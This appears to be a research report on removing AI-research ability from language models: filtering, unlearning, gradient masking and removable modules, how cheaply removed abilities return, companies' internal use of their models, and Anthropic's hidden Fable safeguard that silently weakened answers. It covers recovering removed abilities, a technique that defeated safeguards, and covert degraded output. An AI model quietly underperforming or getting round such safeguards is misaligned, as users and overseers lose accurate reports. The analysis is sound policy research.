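If ordinary training gives a model some research ability, a developer under a capability ban would have to remove that ability or prevent the model from acquiring it. Whether this works depends on how much general ability the model loses along with a given amount of research ability, and on how much effort it takes to restore the research ability compared with learning it from scratch. Customers won't want a model that has lost too much general ability. If the research ability is easy to restore, the developer has only hidden it, much as a company does when it blocks certain requests but leaves the model unchanged.

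Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give Google DeepMind's standard for true removal: restoring the ability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. This can be written as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery ratio}=\frac{\text{retraining that restores the ability after removal}}{\text{retraining that creates it in a model that never had it}}$$

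A ratio near 1 meets the standard, and a ratio near 0 means the ability was never removed. Shah and colleagues call removal technically elusive and warn that it may damage useful functions too much to be practical. Some later experiments have come close to the standard, but only for knowledge of subjects such as biology and medicine.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to delete a topic from the pretraining text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that might help someone build a weapon. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. The strictest version deleted all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed those from the last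 phase of training and kept about half.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Filtering the data took less than 1 percent of the training compute. On threat-related questions, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

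To measure recovery, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this retraining, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo defences that developers add after training. However, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used 0.06 percent as much text as the original training. A small group with a downloaded model could do the same, and a frontier company could do far more.

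Deleting whole documents is crude, because an article about farming may contain a single sentence on dangerous bacteria. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a small network to label individual tokens as medical or not. During pretraining, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

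The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It became slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but no worse at more distant subjects. For AI research, the closest subjects are programming and data analysis, which customers pay for.

Filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by deleting more text, but that lowers performance on everything else.

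### Unlearning after training

A government might prohibit an ability that finished models already have. Retraining them all on filtered text would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove an ability by altering the finished model, which is called unlearning.

One widely tested method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal calculations move towards a random pattern when it processes text on the topic to be forgotten, but stay close to what they were before training when it processes text on unrelated topics.

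RMU is easy to apply but also easy to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, recovering the lost ability after token filtering took 13 times as much medical text as it did after RMU. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, so the advantage of filtering depends heavily on how well it is done.

Unlearning is weak partly because nobody knows where a model stores what it has learned. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, into weights they had chosen in advance, in models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They then applied leading unlearning methods. The models stopped giving out the details, but the methods had mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers applied a simple method to the right weights,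 it erased the details much more durably.

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks that suppress certain signals when a question touches on a forbidden topic. Under hostile questioning, models with these networks revealed about 5 percent of the forbidden facts, compared with 25 percent for the best rival method. Because the original model is intact, anyone who has the weights can delete the added networks and recover the knowledge with almost no effort, although Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone.

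Unlearning can also damage abilities that the developer wants to keep. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) reports that unlearning often has unintended effects on a model's wider abilities, and that it is hard to verify whether it has worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that unlearning makes models safer but prevents some beneficial uses of the removed abilities.

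### Storing a topic where it can be deleted

Removal may work best when the developer knows where the knowledge is stored, and a developer can choose that location before training starts. A method called gradient routing controls which weights a given text can change during training, so that knowledge of one topic collects in a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. They tested it on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, from which they wanted to remove biology. The method has five steps:

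1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the topic. In this experiment, it was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, the program calculates changes for all the weights but applies them only to the reserved part.
3. When the model trains on text that is clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
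4. Text without a clear label changes the whole network in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Labelling mistakes do less harm here than in filtering, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same topic also changes mainly that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens.

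In the Wikipedia experiment, the model with biology removed needed only about 5 or 6 percent more compute to match an ordinary model's general performance. It also kept more knowledge of chemistry and medicine than a model trained on strictly filtered data, because the strict filter had deleted those neighbouring subjects along with biology.

Restoring biology knowledge to the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking took 92 million tokens of biology text. The strictly filtered model, which had seen almost no biology, needed the same amount, so the recovery ratio was about 1. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million tokens, for a ratio of about 0.14. In this small experiment, Selective Gradient Masking met DeepMind's standard and RMU fell far short. Shilov and colleagues measured ability by how well the models predicted text, because models of this size are too weak for demanding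 tests.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small module each for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on a topic always changed that topic's module but changed the shared network only part of the time. A company could then switch the modules on or off for different customers. In a model with 800 million weights, this worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data for every customer group, and training took a fifth as much computation.

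| Method | Model size and topic | Removal cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights; biological threats | None observed on general tests | Resisted 305 million tokens |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | Up to 1.8 billion; medicine | Slightly worse at biology | 13 times as much text as after RMU |
| Selective Gradient Masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million; biology | 5 to 6 percent more compute | 92 million tokens, 7 times as much as after RMU |
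| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 50 million to 5 billion; four topics | Small | About as hard as after filtering, in a test with 0.5 million tokens |

The methods that come close to the standard all act during pretraining, and they seem to work better on larger models. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed topics widened as the models grew, while the gap on everything else stayed small. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, though, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the trend continues.

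### Attempts to remove programming

Programming is a skill rather than a body of facts, so attempts to remove it are closer to what a ban would require. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove programming ability from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, while keeping its mathematical ability. They had the model write about 1,000 solutions to programming exercises, trained a small add-on to produce more text like them, and subtracted that add-on from the model's weights. They then used school mathematics problems to train a second add-on, added it to the weights, and subtracted programming once more.

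The model's score on MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, fell from about 56 percent to zero. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4 to 65.1 percent. The two scores moved together in the intermediate steps. The first subtraction cut mathematics to 59.6 percent and programming to 4.5 percent. The mathematics training then raised them to 68.2 and 8.5 percent, and the second subtraction cut programming to zero.

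With Mistral-7B, another open model, the programming score again fell to zero, while the mathematics score rose from 37.6 to 44.1 percent. This may not be a clean separation, because the mathematics add-on had learned from GSM8K's own practice problems. The gain may reflect only that practice, and other kinds of reasoning could have suffered unnoticed. Xie and colleagues also did not test how quickly the programming ability would return.

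Even if this result lasted, it would be of little use to a developer facing a ban, who needs a model that can still program but cannot do research. A closer comparison is removing one kind of code from a model that must still write other kinds. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, used existing unlearning methods to make a model forget particular copyrighted programs. The methods were about 90 percent effective but reduced the model's general programming ability by more than 60 percent. Some of the altered models refused to write code, repeated line breaks or produced programs with broken syntax.

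Jiang and colleagues attribute the damage to the strictness of code, since a small change can break a whole program. Their own method balanced forgetting and usefulness better, so the damage is not inevitable. But they were removing specific programs, which are much easier to define than the ability to write good training code.

The Lisp module is more encouraging, since Roland and colleagues removed one programming language and kept others. However, Lisp looks very different from most languages, and a program can recognise it by its file type. Code for training neural networks is mostly ordinary Python, and much of it loads data, handles errors and records results as other software does.

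### From facts to research skill

No published experiment appears to have removed machine-learning research ability from a model. One obstacle is that most removal studies use small models that can't do research. A convincing test would need a model that can complete tasks like those in PostTrainBench. The experimenters would have to lower its research scores, confirm that it still did well on customers' programming tasks, and then measure how much retraining it took to restore the research scores.

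The results for biology may well not carry over to AI research. A classifier can identify documents that contain facts about a virus, but a model can learn the skills of a research engineer from text on almost any subject. For example, a filter for machine learning text would not catch a discussion of why a database has slowed down. That discussion can still teach a model to change one thing at a time and measure the effect, which is also how an engineer finds the fault in a training run.

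Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem in their work. Their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would find the tokens that improve medical ability. For medicine, the two sets overlapped enough for the filter to work. For research, they could be very different, and a filter that removed everything useful to a researcher would also remove many of the tokens that make a model good at programming.

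Roland and colleagues also say that when a forbidden ability overlaps heavily with a desired one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method, including their modules. Their measurements suggest how much a model can learn about a topic from other data. In one test, where only half the training data had labels, an 800-million-weight model with the modules deleted could still predict text on the removed topics as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. They attribute such remaining ability in small models mostly to general language patterns. AI research has much more in common with the remaining data than nuclear physics does, so a model would probably keep more of its AI research ability.

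A developer who removes a research skill might also partly rebuild it after pretraining by training the model to fix customers' software, because practice at one skill often improves others. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on encyclopedia articles did not bring back the missing biology. That result may not apply to debugging, which teaches part of a research engineer's job, because the articles did not teach the missing subject. Roland and colleagues list the effect of later training on their modules as an open question.

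### Removing only machine-learning knowledge

A developer might only need to remove a model's knowledge of machine learning, and could leave its programming and reasoning skills alone. That knowledge comes from sources such as papers, manuals for training software and the code of existing models. Much of this material is in identifiable documents, so the results for biology are more relevant here than they are for the shared skills. The May 2024 proposal to leave machine-learning papers out of pretraining was a version of this approach. Rathi and Radford expect that token filtering would also work for text about how developers test and monitor their models.

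Customers would lose more from the removal of research ability than from the removal of virology, because many of them build machine-learning systems or use closely related statistics. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points to another loss. By the usual definition, a model has unlearned a text if it is equivalent to a model that was never trained on that text. If training on machine-learning papers improved a model's reasoning, unlearning them would have to undo that improvement. A method that kept the improvement might still be useful, but it would suppress the knowledge rather than unlearn it.

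The bigger weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of scientific papers. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden topic, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But retraining the models before giving them the abstracts overcame every combination of defences.

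This is only indirect evidence about research. The questions were meant to be easy for anyone with the abstract, and fixing a failed training run takes more than finding a sentence in a text. Still, research agents work for hours with access to files and often to the internet, and the organizations using them have good reason to provide good reference material. A capable model could also work out some of the missing methods. For instance, the standard procedure for calculating gradients applies the chain rule from calculus.

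How much would the knowledge have to slow research to matter? Suppose that its absence made AI researchers $k$ times less productive. In the model of Chan and colleagues, research labour grows in proportion to software quality once AI does all the research. The filtered researchers would then match today's unfiltered ones when software had become $k$ times better. With a doubling every four and a half months, the delay in months would be

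$$\text{delay}\approx 4.5\,\log_2 k$$

Halving researchers' productivity would cause a delay of four and a half months, and cutting it tenfold would cause a delay of about 15 months. A three-year delay would require researchers to be 256 times less productive. These figures assume that progress continues at its present pace and that the handicap never shrinks. The second assumption is optimistic about the filter, because agents could write down what they worked out and reuse it.

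The 7,000-fold figure for medicine measures how well a model predicts medical text from memory. It doesn't show that a filter would slow a model down that much at a job in which it could look things up. A filter for machine-learning knowledge would more plausibly lead an agent to do some extra reading and make some avoidable mistakes. That could delay automated research by months, which might be useful as part of a broader agreement, but it would not stop a strong model from doing research.

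### Recovery by the developer

Most of these experiments concern an outsider who has obtained a model and wants to restore its dangerous knowledge. Under a ban on research ability, the developer may have the strongest motive to restore it, and it already has the deleted text, the chips and the staff. Rathi and Radford note that a developer could train filtered material back into a model fairly efficiently. They regard this as an advantage because a company could offer the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one, but an inspector would have to treat it as a loophole in the ban.

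DeepMind's standard doesn't close the loophole, because it compares the training needed to recover an ability only with the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it, and that amount can be small. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues mixed the 92 million biology tokens with an equal amount of other text, so the retraining used about 5 percent as many tokens as the original training set. This counted as true removal under the standard, yet a company that could afford the original training could easily afford the retraining.

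Adding research skill to a model that already programs well may take even less training. Cai and colleagues raised small models' research scores by training them on about 17,000 examples of another model's work. Those models' pretraining data probably covered machine learning, so a model trained without that material would need more examples, though it would have less to learn if its general abilities were stronger.

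## How AI companies use their general models for research

AI companies do much of their own research with the models they sell, sometimes before customers get them, so they have a strong reason not to remove research ability from those models. Critics of a capability ban can cite this practice as evidence that the same model serves both AI research and general use. The companies' figures support that claim better for research engineering than for research taste.

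### The code that Claude writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company accepted into its shared codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic counts the lines of code that reach production and works out which ones Claude wrote. It considers the resulting share conservative, because its system misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary programs generate. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more if scripts and experimental code are included. Researchers write a lot of such code, and much of it never reaches production.

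But the 80 percent covers the whole company, not just its research. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's customer service for programmers by a factor of a thousand. This work was valuable, but it didn't produce a better model. A count of lines also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. To see how much research an eightfold increase might bring, let $C$ be the amount of code, $H$ everything else that goes into research, and $Y$ the research that results. A common assumption in economics is

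$$Y=C^{a}H^{1-a}$$

where $a$ measures how much research depends on code. If only $C$ changes, research output rises by a factor of $8^a$, which is 1.5 for $a=0.2$, 2 for $a=1/3$ and 2.8 for $a=0.5$. If Claude also uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the middle figure falls from 2 to 1.6.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers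 can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks research work directly. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development the company's AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

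IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 broader and narrower kinds of work, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work and how much AI contributed.
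4. A separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude led 26 percent of the work, meaning it could do most of the job from a general instruction while people supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

This measure is closer to AI research ability than a count of code, but it estimates Claude's share of the work, which can differ from its share of the progress. Launching a hundred routine tests may contribute less to the next model than one good decision about its training data. The ratings also come from Claude, which might overrate its own contribution or miss help that people gave each other in conversation. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

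The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months also partly reflects the scale's category boundaries. If Claude goes from needing three corrections on a task to needing none, the task moves into the AI-led category, even though Claude may already have been doing most of it.

### OpenAI and Google

Chan and colleagues quote statements that METR collected from other companies for a May 2026 report. OpenAI said it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and that agents able to run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google said it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Neither statement includes figures, and Google's description would cover both a researcher who asks a chatbot for one suggestion and one who delegates a whole project.

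OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves, so the ratio doesn't show how much research agents did compared with people. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile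 used more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI links the increase to its coding agent, Codex, but acknowledges that its researchers also had much more compute than in 2025.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest type in January, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. In the last six months of the data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

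Agents therefore mostly do the parts of AI research that resemble other software work, which companies outside the AI industry also buy. How much an agent writes is a poor measure of its influence, though, since it could shape a project with a one-paragraph plan that takes much more code to carry out.

### Measurements that companies could add

Each company chose what to publish and how to measure it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 standard measurements, because tests of a model's ability may not reflect how much it speeds up real work. They recommend using several together, since each has weaknesses. Five of the measurements would fill gaps in the companies' figures.

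| Measurement | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Whether people still improve the results | The outcome depends on the people and tasks chosen |
| Software that tracks researchers' time | Whether people have moved from writing code to directing and checking AI | It misses thinking done away from a computer, and staff may object |
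| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Hiring also depends on funding, and people may become more valuable until AI can do everything |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are taking over from paid staff | The share also rises when training runs get larger |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much the company trusts AI with | Staff may not use all the freedom the list allows |

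Staff surveys are also among the 14, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that they could understate real gains. Once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their estimates. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and recruitment, but perhaps to omit weak ones. The share of code that AI writes is also an imperfect measure of its use in AI research. Alphabet reports that AI generates half of Google's new code, but that includes code for its search engine, maps and email.

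Outside evaluators can correct for some of this selection. METR used evidence from inside Anthropic to estimate that the company's models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data, which Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. The estimate applies to "well specified tasks", which are the easiest to test, so it may not hold for open-ended research.

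METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check most of the report's reasoning. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

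Frontier companies also have written policies that set levels of dangerous ability and the precautions to take at each one, and several of these levels concern AI research. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level was full automation of AI research. One sign of this would be OpenAI continuing to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time each took in 2024.

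Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, also had two levels. A model would reach one if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it could replace, at about the same cost, any Google team working to improve AI.

Some of these levels depend on the company as much as on the model. A model that doubles the pace of research at a company with a million chips might achieve little at a university with a hundred. An inspector who had only the model could test whether it can do an engineer's job, but not how much it had sped up a company's progress. Lawmakers would therefore have to rewrite an acceleration threshold before using it in a capability ban.

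Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 shows how hard it is to apply even a simple threshold. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully automates anyone's job.

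By summer, Anthropic's models were closer to the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the company's August report, which covers its models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Experts with access to confidential data thus could not say for certain whether a model had crossed it.

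OpenAI's research intern was a development goal, so it does not show whether any of the company's models has crossed a safety threshold. Two models could both complete well-defined tasks that take a few days, yet differ greatly in how much they help a mid-career researcher.

Crossing a threshold also need not end research at the company. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in a different ability, cyberattack. It restricted the model to research environments with higher security. Over the next week, a group of training workloads used 59 percent less computing power for Astra-class models and 17 percent more for other models, and the increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 percent. A single week is little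 evidence, but a company that loses the use of one model can evidently move much of its computing power to others.

### Why companies use one model for both

AI companies' use of their own general models shows that one model can be good enough both to sell and to speed up AI research. It doesn't show that a model good enough to sell must also be good at research, because companies would have reasons to use one model for both even if research ability were easy to separate from general ability. Training a second frontier model would be very expensive. Staff already have the company's product, and the faults they find while using it help the company improve it for customers.

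Like benchmark scores, the companies' internal figures can't show how well the models would do research without training on research tasks. OpenAI wants an automated researcher, so it has a strong incentive to provide such training, while a developer under a ban would have an incentive to avoid it. No company has yet had a reason to find out how good a product it could make while keeping research ability low.

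Anthropic argues that research taste may not matter much. In its view, most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, a good commercial coding model could speed up research considerably even with poor research taste. However, as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a new bottleneck, and the company now also uses Claude to review code.

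General models may be gaining some of the missing judgement too. Anthropic looked for moments in its researchers' work with Claude Code when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Across 129 such moments, it rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent.

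Anthropic had picked these moments because the person had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher in the middle of a project doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so following the model every time could do more harm than good. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, although Anthropic may have trained the newer one on similar decisions.

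A company would provide better evidence that research ability can be separated from general ability if it trained a model for its own research that was far better at research than its commercial model but had about the same general ability. The difference would show that research depends on something customers don't need, which a developer could leave out of its products. A larger general model that the company had not yet released would not show this. For instance, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release, but customers later received it too.

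If governments consider a doubling in the pace of AI progress dangerous, and METR is right that AI caused much of the doubling at Anthropic, a legal limit low enough to prevent such a doubling would probably have ruled out some of the models Anthropic was selling at the time. A limit aimed only at fully autonomous research would have allowed all of these models, since Claude did none of the company's research without people.

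## Anthropic's restriction on frontier model development in Claude Fable

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict one kind of AI research help in a model it was selling to the public. It left the ability in the weights, but aimed to recognise requests for help with building frontier models and give weaker answers only to those. What happened to this use restriction gives some idea of how well a company can tell AI research from ordinary coding.

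### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model has extra safeguards but the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use. Anthropic's launch announcement described separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

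The announcement left out a further safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed only in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post from the following day, reproduces the original passage. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM means large language model). Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training a model across many chips, and AI chip design. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would get no notice.

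Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model receives it, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or attaching a small number of extra trained weights. All three leave the original weights unchanged, so the company can choose whether to apply them to each request.

Early prototypes of the restriction caused repeated reasoning failures, which suggests that weakening a running model at one kind of work can disrupt its reasoning more widely. Anthropic found that the model showed no more signs of distress with the released version than without any restriction, but this doesn't show how well it reasoned.

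### The traffic figures

In the original system card, Anthropic estimated that the hidden measures would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Anthropic rewrote the passage on 11 June, replacing both figures with a statement that the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The estimates therefore apply only to the original measure, which lasted a few days, and not to its replacement.

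They are also hard to compare with the launch announcement's figure, which was that less than 5 percent of sessions had a visible switch to Opus 4.8 for any reason. A session can contain many requests, and the hidden measures caused no switches.

The safeguard could still be a serious obstacle for the few organisations that work on training infrastructure, even if almost nobody else notices it. If 0.1 percent of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would affect 0.03/0.1, or 30 percent, of their traffic. If they used Claude ten times as much, it would affect 3 percent.

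### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote that it was worried about accelerating AI development in general, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It was particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical measure would also hinder "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

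A spokesperson later gave a national security reason, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to erode that lead, for instance by optimising adversaries' chips.

These reasons apply even if a model cannot automate research. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The company still considered the model's help worth withholding from competitors.

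The original passage gave no reason for the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggests that people trying to defeat a safeguard can tell from a visible block whether they have succeeded, but can learn much less from a slightly worse answer. But the author wonders why Anthropic would then use visible blocks for cyberattacks and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous.

### The objections

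Most of the anger was about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it did elsewhere. Users' frequent complaints about over-sensitive classifiers had helped Anthropic improve them, but users can't report false alarms they can't see. Outsiders would also have had trouble noticing if the company had gradually widened the safeguard. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared academics could no longer benchmark the model properly. A low score on a research test might reflect the safeguard instead of the model's ability.

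Others objected that frontier development has no clear boundary. AI safety researchers also train models and study their internal workings, often with coding agents. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that, of many friends in the field who were asked, almost none could tell whether their own projects would trigger the safeguard. Some of that uncertainty came from the secrecy, since a visible block would have told them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the restriction would also hamper AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, but its other classifiers had a record of blocking harmless requests.

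The objection about power would apply even to a perfectly accurate and visible safeguard. Anthropic would keep its best model for its own research while competitors, universities and open-source developers had to use a weaker one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake, but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some were competitive.

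Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse policy. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

Howard's rule would reduce the concentration of power, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. A company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. As the new leader, it would have to stop using its own model for research, while the former leader could use that model to overtake it. The leader could also keep doing research with its older models. Still, Howard identified a real gap in Anthropic's policy, which slowed only other people's research. His rule would also require someone to distinguish AI research from other coding inside the leading company, where Claude writes most of the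 code.

### From hidden measures to a visible switch

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. It told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other restricted areas. Programmers connecting their own software to Claude would receive a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have another model answer automatically.

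Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, published at launch, had no refusal category for AI development. By mid-June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* included one called "frontier_llm", which let customers count how often the safeguard stopped their requests.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. A reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon reported a likely one. Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was so good that the reader would not have noticed the switch without being notified. A single report can't establish an error rate, but it shows a weakness of the hidden version, since even an expert may be unable to tell a weakened answer from a normal one.

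### Later revisions

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month because of US export controls, which were prompted by a technique for defeating Fable's safeguards. Fable was back by 1 July with a new classifier against that technique, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

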